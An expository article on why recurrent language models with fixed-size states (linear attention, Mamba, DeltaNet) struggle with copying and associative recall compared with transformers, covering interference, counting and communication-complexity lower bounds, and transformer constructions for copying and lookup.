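# The Fixed-Size Recurrent State as a Limit on Copying and Associative Recall

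## What is a fixed-size state, and what do copying and recall ask of it?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models are transformers, which keep a record of every token they process, so the record grows with the text. A recurrent language model instead keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state, and updates it at each token. Classical recurrent neural networks (RNNs), state-space models such as Mamba, and linear attention models all work this way. Apart from short buffers for the last few tokens, the recurrent state is the model's only record of the earlier text.

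The state takes up no more memory after a million tokens than after a hundred, so the model can process long inputs efficiently. But once the state has lost a detail, the model cannot retrieve it from anywhere else. Two simple tasks expose this loss. Copying requires the model to reproduce a passage token for token, and associative recall requires it to return the value paired with a given key in the text.

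### How attention keeps every token

A language model takes the tokens so far and outputs, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model turns each input token into a vector, whose length is the model's width, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part processes every position separately, and another part, the sequence mixer, brings in information from earlier positions. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the top layer's vector at the last position, so earlier tokens can affect the prediction only through the sequence mixers. Transformers and recurrent models differ in what their sequence mixers keep from earlier positions.

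The transformer's mixer is softmax attention. From the vector at position $t$ it computes three new vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The output is a weighted average of all values up to that point:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\, v_i$$

(In practice, models also divide each product $q_t^\top k_i$ by the square root of the vectors' dimension.) The product is large when the query and key point in the same direction, and the exponential turns a moderately better match into a much larger weight. For example, if a query's product is 10 with one key and 1 with each of a thousand others, the matching key gets about 89% of the total weight. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each on its own smaller queries, keys and values.

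Any later query might match any earlier key, so an attention layer has to keep every key and its value. It stores them in the key-value cache, which grows by the same amount with every token. Reading the cache takes longer as the text grows, which slows generation.

### How linear attention sums the record into one matrix

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, found a way to avoid the growing store. In its simplest form, their method drops the exponential and the denominator. What remains is $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i$, and since matrix products can be regrouped, the query can move outside the sum. Everything that depends on the past then collapses into one matrix $S_t$:

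$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The first equation is the update, in which the layer adds the outer product $k_t v_t^\top$, a table of every key entry multiplied by every value entry, to the running total. The layer can then discard the key and the value. The second equation is the readout, in which the layer multiplies the total by the current query. The 2020 version also passes queries and keys through a fixed function before multiplying them and normalises the result, but many later models omit the normalisation.

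The sum over tokens and the matrix give the same answer algebraically, so regrouping loses nothing. The loss comes from dropping the exponential. With the scores from the earlier illustration, the one good match now has a weight of 10 out of 1,010, or about 1%. The thousand poor matches have the other 99%, so they make up most of the output unless their values happen to cancel.

For example, if keys have two entries and values have one, the state matrix holds just two numbers. Storing the value 4 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under the key (0, 1) gives the state (4, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly 4. In two dimensions, a third key can't be perpendicular to both of these, so it must overlap at least one. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps both. Storing the value 6 under it changes the state to (7.6, 7.8), so the query (1, 0) returns 7.6 instead of 4, and the query (0.6, 0.8) returns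 10.8 instead of 6.

This error is called interference. Other associations in the same state get mixed into the answer in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the query. In *Triadic Linear Attention*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) point out that overloading such a state gradually worsens retrieval, whereas a model that keeps only the last few hundred tokens loses each older token all at once. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off of a fixed-size state as giving up the ability to address past items individually.

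### The forget gate, the delta rule and the short convolution

Plain addition never removes anything, and the entries of the state tend to grow with the length of the text. Later models therefore change the update and leave the readout as it was. One change is the forget gate, a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old state before the new pair goes in:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

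In recent models the gate depends on the current input, so the layer can learn when to clear the state and when to preserve it. A gate held at 0.9 leaves about a third of a stored pair after ten steps. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) used a decaying sum of outer products four years before *Transformers are RNNs*. Its decay factor was a constant 0.95, and the same vector served as both key and value.

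The delta rule is more selective. It looks up what the state currently returns for the new key and writes only the correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

Here $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is the value the state already returns for the key, and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it the new value replaces. In the two-number example, the state (4, 3) returns 4.8 for the key (0.6, 0.8) before any value is stored under that key. This is 1.2 short of the new value, 6, so with $\beta_t = 1$ the delta rule adds 1.2 times the key, and the state becomes (4.72, 3.96). The state now returns exactly 6 for the new key. For the key (1, 0) it returns 4.72 instead of 4, a much smaller error than with plain addition, which gave 7.6.

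The short convolution sits in front of the recurrent step. It replaces each query, key and value by a learned mix of its versions at the last few positions, often four:

$$u'_t = c_0 \odot u_t + c_1 \odot u_{t-1} + c_2 \odot u_{t-2} + c_3 \odot u_{t-3}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This small component matters a good deal for recall. In a text that reads "A 4", the 4 comes one token after the A, but the layer writes one key and one value per position. The convolution lets it take the key from the A and the value from the 4 at the same step. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, note that a single layer can do key-value lookup this way, without a layer below it to line the pairs up. The convolution needs the last three inputs, which make up the short local buffer that recurrent models keep beside the state.

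Lindqvist and Orvieto write ten recurrent architectures in this notation, and all ten have essentially the same readout, $S_t^\top q_t$. Six of them cover the variations that matter most for recall.

| Model | Update | Effect on what the state already holds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | Leaves it in place |
| Mamba-2 | $a_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | Shrinks all of a head's matrix by one factor |
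| Gated linear attention | $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | Shrinks each row by a factor of its own |
| DeltaNet | $S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t (v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$ | Overwrites the answer for the current key |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\tilde S + \beta_t k_t (v_t - \tilde S^\top k_t)^\top$, where $\tilde S = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$ | Shrinks everything by one factor, then overwrites that answer |
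| Kimi Delta Attention | The same, but with $\tilde S = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) S_{t-1}$ | Shrinks row by row, then overwrites that answer |

### One scheme for all recurrent models

Mamba-2 differs from linear attention by a single factor in the table. Classical RNNs differ more. Their state is a vector $h_t$, and a typical update is $h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + C x_t)$, where $W$ and $C$ are learned matrices and $f$ is a nonlinear function. But they also consist of an update and a readout. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this shared structure to define a very broad class of models. Each has a finite set of possible states, a rule that turns the old state and the new token into a new state, and a function that turns the state into an output. The class includes Mamba, linear attention and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a classical RNN with gates.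 The definition limits only the memory that depends on the input, not the number of learned weights or the work that goes into an update. This limit is enough to prove that no such model can copy arbitrarily long inputs.

The shape of a fixed-size state strongly affects how many numbers it can hold. Ba and colleagues put the short-term memory of an ordinary RNN or LSTM with $H$ units on the order of $H$ numbers. A matrix state grows with the square of the key and value length, so a key and a value of 128 entries each give a matrix of 16,384 entries. *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention* (2025) explains that linear attention and its successors apply no nonlinear function between one state and the next, so they can process the positions of a training text in parallel, while a classical RNN has to process them in order.

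The state size, $S$, is the count of numbers in the recurrent state of one layer, with all heads included. (The letter with a time index, $S_t$, is the matrix itself.)

### What copying and recall demand

In the copying task, the model receives a string followed by a marker that means "copy", and must then output the string in order. Given k, p, d, a and the marker, the correct output is k, p, d, a. Experimenters usually draw the tokens at random, so the string has no pattern or gist that the model could store instead. When the marker arrives, the model must be able to recover every token and its position from the state.

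Two ways of scoring copying give very different figures. Jelassi and colleagues count a string as correct only if every token is correct. Lindqvist and Orvieto count correct tokens individually and use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if its own predictions were wrong. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would copy a 300-token string perfectly in only about 5% of attempts.

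Associative recall requires less output than copying. The model reads A 4 B 3 C 6, then the query C, and has to output 6. Any pair could be queried, so the state has to hold all three until the query arrives. The amount of information it has to hold grows with the number of pairs, even though the answer is always one token.

That single-query version turned out to be too easy. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, studied gated convolutions, models that mix positions through learned filters which stay the same for every input. These models solved single-query recall perfectly at most lengths and yet lagged behind attention at recalling earlier material in real text. The older tests had asked one question per input, at a fixed place, with a vocabulary often below 50 tokens. So Arora and colleagues defined multi-query associative recall, or MQAR: at every position, check whether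 the current token has appeared before, and if so output the token that followed it. After

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

come the queries A, C, F, E and B, and the right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

Lindqvist and Orvieto build their MQAR inputs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. Each input starts with all the key-value pairs, followed by filler with queries scattered through it. Every sequence pairs keys and values afresh, so a model has to get the answers from the text it just read rather than from training. Researchers can add pairs until a model fails, which makes MQAR the standard test of recall capacity, the number of pairs a trained model retrieves correctly from a state of a given size.

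### Why ordinary text needs them

Small lookups are common in ordinary prose, not just in strings of random letters and digits. *Zoology* gives the example of a text that explains "Hakuna Matata" as "no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no", so a model can find the next word in the first mention. Similarly, if a text introduces Tim Rice, a model can use that mention to predict "Rice" after a later "Tim". A model might know these two phrases from training, but it can't know a private person's surname, an invoice number or a newly invented function name that way.

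Arora and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They counted tokens that complete a two-token sequence already present in the same text, leaving out sequences that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data because a model may have learned those. In the Pile, a large public collection of training text, 6.4% of tokens qualified. Lindqvist and Orvieto applied a similar rule to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and got 1.7%. On the uncopyrighted part of the Pile, they got 3.8% or 4.3%, depending on how they split the text into tokens. The rate therefore depends on the text as well as the tokenization. The rule counts only exact repetition, and Arora and colleagues note that models often need to link looser matches, such as synonymous phrases.

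In some uses, a few per cent of tokens account for most of the value. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, list information extraction, reading comprehension and writing code with custom variable and function names as examples. Jelassi and colleagues test models on a made-up phone book, where the model has to give the number for one name from a list of names and numbers. An approximate summary of the list is no use for this task because every digit must be correct.

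### How large the two kinds of memory are

An illustrative model gives a sense of scale. Let it have 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. As a transformer it stores a key and a value of 2,048 numbers each, per token and per layer:

- 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 8 KiB per token in one layer
- 24 × 8 KiB = 192 KiB per token in the whole model
- 4,096 × 192 KiB = 768 MiB for a text of 4,096 tokens

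Built from linear attention with 16 heads, the same model has keys and values of 128 entries in each head, and so a 128 by 128 matrix per head:

- $S$ = 16 × 128 × 128 = 262,144 numbers in one layer, or 512 KiB
- 24 × 512 KiB = 12 MiB in the whole model, at any length of text

The cache takes 12 mebibytes for 64 tokens, about a paragraph of text, which is the same size as the state. At 4,096 tokens the cache is 64 times as large as the state, and the ratio keeps rising as the text gets longer. In each layer, for each unit of width, the state holds 128 numbers and the cache adds two per token, so the two are equal after 128 / 2 = 64 tokens, regardless of the number of layers or the width.

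Sieberling and colleagues trained a recurrent model with these dimensions, a Gated DeltaNet of about 1.3 billion parameters, and report a state size of 12.6 megabytes, which is the same 12 MiB in decimal units. The transformer they compare it with uses less memory per token than the illustrative one because groups of eight query heads share a single set of keys and values. This cuts the cache to 24 KiB per token, so it doesn't reach the size of the state until 512 tokens. Sharing shrinks the cache by a constant factor, but the cache still grows with every token, unlike the state.

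Researchers were already using copying and recall to test neural memory in the 2010s. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) used both tests and found that an LSTM trained to copy up to 20 random vectors degraded quickly beyond that length, while a network with a separate addressable memory could still copy longer sequences. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) adapted a 1997 setup in which a network must reproduce ten symbols after a long run of blanks. Ba and colleagues tested recall with strings such as c9k8j3f1??c, where the answer is 9.

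## Why can attention copy a long input when a fixed-size state cannot?

A fixed-size state can take only finitely many values, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Beyond some length, two different inputs must therefore leave the model in the same state, and from then on it responds to both in the same way. The proofs that recurrent models can't copy or look up arbitrarily long inputs all rely on this collision. Attention avoids it by keeping a record that grows with the input, and even a small transformer can search that record well enough to copy very long strings.

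### Counting the states

Jelassi and colleagues proved the limit on copying by comparing the number of states the model can be in when it reaches the copy marker with the number of strings it might have to reproduce. After the marker, the model computes each output token from its state, then updates the state with that token as its only new input. The state at the marker therefore determines the entire output, so a model with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states has at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible outputs.

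Suppose the strings have three letters, each a or b, and the state consists of two bits. There are eight strings but only four states, so the model can output at most four different strings and must get at least four of the eight wrong.

In general there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$ over $D$ symbols. If all of them are equally likely, the probability of an error somewhere in the copy satisfies

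$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

A state of $S$ numbers with $b$ bits each has at most $2^{Sb}$ possible values. A model therefore needs a state of at least $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits to correctly copy half of all strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the string.

Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a state with 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits in total. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so this state has room for about 2,050 such tokens. The limit is abrupt if only perfect copies count. At 2,050 tokens, there are slightly more possible states than strings, so the bound allows the model to copy every string perfectly. At 2,051 tokens, there are about 42,000 times as many strings as states, so the model can copy at most about one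 string in 42,000.

Teacher forcing doesn't change this figure, because a model that predicts every token correctly given the correct preceding tokens would also produce the whole string on its own. Per-token accuracy hides the drop, though. A model that stored the first 2,050 tokens of a 2,051-token string and guessed the last one would still score above 99.9%.

### Why more parameters or a better update don't help

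The counting proof doesn't depend on the weights or the update rule. The weights are the same for every input, so they can't store which input the model has just read. If two strings lead to the same state, the model will give the same output for both, however many weights it has.

A better update rule can change which inputs end up in the same state. This helps with real text, because a model can keep likely inputs apart and merge unlikely ones. But if all inputs are equally likely, choosing one set of collisions over another doesn't help. Using more computation on each token doesn't create more states, and any reasoning the model writes out after the input ends is computed from the state.

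The bound relies on finite precision. A model that could store a number with unlimited digits could, in principle, encode a whole book in that number. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, and small errors in the last digits quickly corrupt anything encoded there.

### Looking up one token takes as much memory

The counting argument is easy for copying because the output is long. Lookup returns only one token, and if that token is one of 26 letters, a five-bit state is enough to represent every possible output. Lookup is difficult because the model reads the text before it learns which part matters.

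INDEX, a standard problem in communication complexity (the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together), has this structure. Alice has a string of $N$ bits, and Bob has a position in it. Without knowing the position, Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then give the bit at that position.

She needs $N$ bits. If her message were shorter, there would be fewer messages than strings, so two different strings would produce the same message. Those strings differ in at least one position. If Bob has that position, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one.

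Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, showed that any recurrent model that can look up positions gives Alice and Bob a way to solve INDEX:

1. Alice and Bob each have a copy of the model.
2. Alice runs her copy on the $N$ bits and sends Bob the resulting state.
3. Bob loads the state into his copy, enters his position as the next token and reads off the answer.

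The state is the only information the model has about the input string when it answers, so if the model is correct for every $N$-bit string and every position, the state must have at least $N$ bits. A state of $m$ numbers with $p$ bits each therefore needs $m \ge N/p$. With 16-bit numbers, looking up any of a million random bits takes at least 62,500 numbers.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove the bound for any update function, even one that changes at each step, so it covers LSTMs, state-space models and linear attention. It still holds if the model has arbitrary information about positions, or if an arbitrary function processes the state afterwards. If Bob has to be right only two times in three and both parties may use random choices, the message must still grow in proportion to $N$.

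If Bob's position came first, Alice could wait for that position and keep a single bit. Jelassi and colleagues tested the equivalent in trained models by putting the search key before the text, and their recurrent models then worked well on longer inputs.

### The bound for associative recall

Associative recall is INDEX with keys in place of positions. Alice can turn her string into key-value pairs by using the numbers 1 to $N$ as keys and her bits as values, and Bob can enter his position as the query. If a recurrent model solves every such input, its state after reading the pairs is again a valid message from Alice to Bob, so the state must have at least $N$ bits.

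Arora and colleagues proved the corresponding result for MQAR in their 2024 paper, also using communication complexity. Any recurrent model that solves MQAR on inputs of length $N$ needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to $N$, provided the entries of the state are bounded. This bound grows at the same rate as the one for a single lookup, even though MQAR asks many questions.

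Bhattamishra and colleagues extended the bound to keys that match only approximately. In their nearest-neighbour task, the model reads labelled vectors and must return the label of the one closest to a new vector. MQAR is the special case in which the new vector matches a stored one exactly. A recurrent model needs a state of at least $N/2p$ numbers, while a two-layer transformer can do the task with a width that grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The transformer construction assumes that the closest vector is closer than the others by some minimum margin.

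A model can have enough memory and still fail at recall. Arora and colleagues also proved a limit for gated convolutions whose filters don't depend on the input. The number of layers these models need grows with the logarithm of the length of each token's binary code, while attention needs a fixed number. One such model, Hyena, keeps a record that grows with the text, so the bound on state size doesn't apply to it. It still did poorly on MQAR in their experiments because it has to find the right item in that record.

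### How two attention layers copy a string

A transformer can copy an input by repeatedly finding the place it has reached in it. Jelassi and colleagues built a two-layer transformer that takes the last $n$ tokens it has written (an n-gram), finds the same n-gram in the input, and outputs the token that follows it.

A model copying the input "k p d a p m" has written "k p" so far. With $n = 1$, it would search the input for "p", which occurs twice, once before "d" and once before "m". With $n = 2$, it searches for "k p", which occurs only once, and continues with "d". After writing "a p", it searches for that pair and copies the "m" that follows.

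The first layer prepares the search. Each of its heads averages the token vectors in a window of fixed length that ends at the current position. Subtracting one window from another recovers individual tokens. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens is their sum, and twice the average of the last two is the sum of those two. The difference is exactly the token two places back. By combining windows of different lengths, the layer can assemble three things at each position:

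- a key made from the $n$ tokens before this one
- a value, which is the token at this position
- a query made from the latest $n$ tokens, including this one

The second layer has a single head, which compares the current query with all the keys. A key that matches in all $n$ places scores $n$, and every other key scores at least $1/d$ less, where $d$ is the length of the vector that represents one token. The layer multiplies all the scores by a large constant before taking the exponential, so the match gets nearly all the weight even though the gap is small. The constant needs to grow only logarithmically with the text length.

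The first $n$ output tokens need separate treatment because the model hasn't yet written a full n-gram to search for. The construction adds markers to the keys at the start of the input and matching markers to the queries just after the copy marker. The query for the first output token then matches the key of the first input token, and so on until the model has written a full n-gram.

### How long a string this method can copy

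The method works as long as no n-gram occurs twice. For random strings, Jelassi and colleagues bounded the probability of a repeat. Two given n-grams agree with probability $D^{-n}$, and a string of length $L$ has fewer than $L^2$ pairs of starting points, so

$$P(\text{some n-gram repeats}) < L^2 D^{-n}$$

For 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, the bound is about 0.20 with $n = 4$, 0.008 with $n = 5$, and 0.0003 with $n = 6$. Longer strings need only slightly longer n-grams. For a string 26 times as long (7,800 letters), adding two tokens to the n-gram keeps the bound the same.

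The transformer's width has to grow in proportion to $n \log D$, and so only logarithmically with the string length, whereas a recurrent model's state must grow in proportion to the length. But this compares the transformer's weights with the recurrent model's state, and leaves out the transformer's key-value cache, which still grows with every token.

Ordinary text repeats itself far more than random letters do. A contract may contain the same ten-word clause in several places, and after such a clause, a method that matches only five tokens cannot determine which occurrence it was copying. The bound on the failure probability applies to random strings and would be much too low for such a text.

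### How one layer looks up a position

Lookup by position is even simpler, since the query already identifies the target. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that a single attention layer is enough. They assign each position a vector that serves as its key. When the model reads the number $p$, it uses the vector for position $p$ as its query, so the key at position $p$ matches the query best.

Making the position vectors exactly perpendicular would take a million dimensions for a million positions, because a space of $k$ dimensions has room for only $k$ perpendicular vectors. Nearly perpendicular vectors need far fewer dimensions, because the number that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this by choosing each entry of each vector at random from $+1/\sqrt{k}$ and $-1/\sqrt{k}$. By their formula, about 970 dimensions are enough to keep the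 dot product of any two different vectors below 1/4 for a thousand positions, and about 1,860 are enough for a million.

With these vectors the right key scores at least 3/4 and each wrong one at most 1/4. In a simple sum, as in linear attention, a thousand wrong keys could still outweigh the right one, but softmax attention can suppress them by scaling up the query. If the factor is $\eta$, the weight on the right position is at least

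$$\frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}}$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, a factor of 16 gives the right position about three quarters of the weight, so the layer after attention can recover the exact token by rounding. The factor has to grow only with the logarithm of $N$.

Bhattamishra and colleagues defend, on practical grounds, the fairness of comparing transformers and recurrent models with the same number of parameters, even though the transformer can refer back to $N$ stored vectors and the recurrent model has one state. They argue that researchers usually compare language models of the same size, such as a 7-billion-parameter transformer and a 7-billion-parameter state-space model, so it makes sense to ask what each can do at that size.

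### Do trained transformers copy this way?

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may produce a different solution. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues in 2024 trained a transformer to copy random strings, then gave it strings in which they had replaced one n-gram with a copy of another from the same string. The two occurrences were usually followed by different tokens, so a model that searches for n-grams of that length or shorter should sometimes continue copying from the wrong place.

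Repeats of up to four tokens had little effect on accuracy, but longer repeats reduced it. This suggests that the model finds its place by matching about five tokens. Jelassi and colleagues also calculated how often a perfect n-gram copier would succeed on random strings of various lengths, and the trained transformer's accuracy was close to that of a copier with $n = 5$.

The evidence is good for this model but weaker for transformers in general. The model used the same fixed windows as the theoretical construction, a scheme Jelassi and colleagues call Hard-ALiBi. The version that worked best had six heads with windows, covering the current token and up to five before it. This architecture therefore made matches of roughly that length especially easy to learn. Transformers that encode position differently may use longer matches or track their place in another way.

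### Attention's memory has to grow too

Attention can copy long inputs because its cache grows with them. Jelassi and colleagues point out that this growth is close to the minimum needed to copy random strings. Their transformer needs memory proportional to the string's length, apart from logarithmic factors, and the counting bound shows that any model whose outputs depend only on a stored state needs nearly as much.

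Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, proved a memory bound for softmax attention in general, not just for copying. Any algorithm that computes attention's outputs for arbitrary inputs, even one that compresses the cache, must store on the order of $nd$ bits for $n$ tokens with keys and values of $d$ entries each. The bound holds as long as $d$ is at least of the order of $\log n$.

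The proof uses INDEX again, this time with a table of $n \times d$ bits. Alice enters each row as a value and gives it one of $n$ nearly perpendicular keys. She then sends Bob the algorithm's entire memory. To read a bit in row $i$, Bob enters a query that points in the direction of key $i$ and is long enough for the softmax to put most of its weight on that key. The output is then close to row $i$, so Bob can read the bit. An algorithm with less memory would make Alice's message shorter than INDEX allows.

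The bound holds even if every output entry may be off by a constant percentage and the algorithm may fail one time in ten. A fixed-size recurrent state that always reproduced the outputs of softmax attention would be in effect a cache compressed to a constant size, so this theorem also rules it out.

Haris and Onak also showed that sparse attention isn't enough to save memory. In their construction, nearly all the attention weight falls on one token, but the algorithm still has to keep every token because Bob's query could point to any of them. Saving memory requires some regularity in which tokens matter. Sliding-window attention, for example, can discard everything older than its window because the model will never attend to it.

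Many practical methods for compressing caches rely on regularities like this. Some keep the most recent tokens and the first few, which often receive a large share of attention throughout the text. Others keep tokens that have already received a lot of attention, or group similar keys together. These methods may work well on ordinary text without contradicting the lower bound, which concerns the worst case and implies that each method must fail on some inputs.

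The $nd$ bound doesn't hold when keys have very few dimensions. Such a small space has room for only a limited number of clearly different keys, so in a long text many keys must be close together. The bound then drops to about $d e^d$, which doesn't depend on the length of the text. Haris and Onak proved that an existing clustering method, SubGen, reaches this lower bound. They add that transformers with such short keys lose much of their expressive power. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves limits similar to the $nd$ bound for tensor attention, which scores pairs of earlier tokens together.

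### The "impossibility triangle"

A recent preprint presents the trade-off as a choice among three properties. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, defines them as follows:

- **Efficiency:** the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.
- **Compactness:** the size of the state doesn't grow with the length of the text.
- **Recall:** the number of key-value pairs the model can retrieve accurately grows in proportion to the length of the text.

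Zhou proves that no model can have all three. The proof compares the information in the state with the information in the values the model must be able to return. It also gives an upper limit on the number of pairs, which depends on the number of bits in the state and the vocabulary size.

The triangle is a useful summary of the engineering choices, but the theorem is about only two of the triangle's three properties, because the proof never uses efficiency. The counting and INDEX arguments had already established that a compact state can't hold a growing number of independent values, no matter how long the model spends on each token.

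Zhou gives the example of a model that keeps a short summary and rereads the whole input whenever a question arrives, which makes it compact and capable of recall but inefficient. The model counts as compact only because Zhou doesn't treat the external storage holding the input as part of the state. The triangle therefore makes sense if "state" means the memory a model carries along, and rereading the source is allowed as a slower alternative.

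The combination of efficiency and recall also needs qualification. Zhou obtains it from a transformer that uses a search structure to find matching keys, and the computation per token grows logarithmically rather than staying constant. An ordinary transformer reads its whole cache for each new token and has neither efficiency nor compactness, as Zhou acknowledges. Haris and Onak proved a related limit on speed. They showed that an algorithm that decides in advance which query-key scores to compute needs time proportional to $nd$ for the last token in the worst case, so a faster search has to choose which scores to compute based on the data.

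Zhou then classifies 52 architectures. The compact ones include Titans and TTT, whose state is a set of neural-network weights that the model trains as it reads the text. Zhou disagrees with some earlier work that described these models as having all three properties, because a network with a fixed number of weights still has a fixed number of bits. A more powerful update may use those bits better, but it can't increase their number.

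### Random strings, real text and practical lengths

The bounds are strictest for inputs that can't be compressed. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry 15.6 bits each, but tokens in ordinary text carry fewer on average because many are easy to predict from those before them. If a model could compress a text to 4 bits per token, the 32,000-bit state from the earlier example could hold 8,000 tokens instead of 2,050. The memory requirement would still grow with the length of the text, but more slowly. Jelassi and colleagues found signs of this effect in trained models, where shuffling the words of a text hurt copying more in Mamba than in transformers.

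The theorems also apply only to exact recall. A summary, the topic of a document or the tone of a conversation may take up very little memory however long the text is, so a fixed-size state can be adequate for tasks that depend on such information.

The bounds often apply only to inputs much longer than those used in experiments. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that for a single recurrent layer with 128 numbers of 64 bits each, their bound rules out lookup only above about 8,000 positions. In their 2024 experiments, recurrent models lost accuracy at far shorter lengths. They trained models to look up a position in strings of 20 to 400 symbols from an alphabet of 64. A one-layer transformer of width 64 became almost perfect within a few thousand training steps. The recurrent models had up to six layers and widths of up to 256, but their accuracy fell on strings longer than 100, even with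 ten times as much training.

A string of 200 such symbols contains 1,200 bits, which would fit in thirty-eight 32-bit numbers, so size alone can't explain why the larger recurrent models failed. Bhattamishra and colleagues interpret the gap mainly as a difference in how fast the models learn, and they leave open whether longer training or bigger models would close it.

The same is true of the copying experiments by Jelassi and colleagues. A random string of 300 letters takes about 1,410 bits, which fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each. The Mamba model they trained on such strings had a width of 1,024, 32 state entries per channel and 24 layers. Mamba doubles the width inside each layer, so its state held about 1.6 million numbers, yet the model needed roughly a hundred times as many training examples as the transformers. In 2026, Zhou tested five architectures on synthetic recall tasks, and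 all of them also retrieved fewer pairs than their memory would have allowed.

The positive results for transformers have a similar limitation. A proof that some set of weights can copy or look up tokens doesn't guarantee that training will produce those weights. To predict a real model's behaviour, the theory would have to cover learning as well as memory.

### Nested brackets, where the advantage reverses

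Some tasks require very little memory but are hard for a single attention layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues studied strings made from two kinds of brackets, such as ( [ ] ), with at most two open at any time. The model has to decide whether every bracket is closed in the right order.

A recurrent model can do this with a tiny state. It only has to track which brackets are open, and there are seven possibilities: none, one of either kind, or one of four ordered pairs. An eighth possibility is that the string has already broken the rules, so three bits are enough for a string of any length.

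The size of a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the string. The proof again uses Alice and Bob, but now Alice has the symbols in the odd positions and Bob has those in the even positions. If the string is a row of pairs like [ ], Alice has all the opening brackets and Bob has all the closing ones, so they have to compare nearly everything. For strings of length $N$, they must exchange at least $N - 1$ bits.

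They could also find the answer by simulating the transformer together. A softmax average is a weighted sum divided by the total weight, so each of them can compute the part that comes from their own positions and send it to the other. For a layer with $H$ heads of width $m$ and numbers of $p$ bits, this takes $3m(p + \log N)H$ bits, and hence

$$mH \ge \frac{N - 1}{3(p + \log N)}$$

This shortcut works however the positions are divided between Alice and Bob. A single message is enough to simulate a recurrent model only if Alice has the beginning of the string and Bob has the rest, because the model processes tokens in order. That division is easy for brackets, since Alice only has to tell Bob which brackets are still open. The difficult division, into odd and even positions, therefore limits the transformer but not the recurrent model.

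The bound is weak at ordinary lengths. With 16-bit numbers, a string of 1,000 brackets requires a combined head width of only 13, and a string of a million requires about 9,300. In the 2024 experiments, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect on strings up to length 100 but was less accurate on longer ones. An LSTM with a state of 64 numbers remained nearly perfect up to length 400.

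The advantage also applies to a narrow range of models. A second attention layer removes the transformer's difficulty, and a two-layer transformer of width 64 did as well as the LSTM. Bhattamishra and colleagues claim the advantage only for nonlinear recurrent models such as LSTMs and exclude state-space models and linear attention.

To check whether the second half of a string repeats the first, recurrent models and one-layer transformers both need a size proportional to the string's length. A two-layer transformer can do this with a width that grows only logarithmically, by comparing each token in the second half with its counterpart in the first and then checking for mismatches. Bhattamishra and colleagues left open whether two-layer transformers have comparable limits, and they explain that their one-layer method can't settle the question.

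## How many associations does a state of a given size hold?

Trained linear-attention models recover about one key-value pair for every 32 numbers in the state, while the counting bound would allow many times more. They recover fewer because they add all the pairs into the same matrix, so each pair adds noise to the answers for all the others.

### How interference builds up

After a linear-attention layer has read $N_f$ key-value pairs (the $f$ stands for facts), its state is the sum of their outer products. Suppose every key has length 1. A query equal to the stored key $k_i$ then returns

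$$S_t^\top k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j^\top k_i)\, v_j$$

The first term is the right value, and the sum is the interference, which vanishes if all the keys are perpendicular. But at most $N$ keys with $N$ entries each can be perpendicular to one another, so a matrix with 128-entry keys can return at most 128 arbitrary values exactly.

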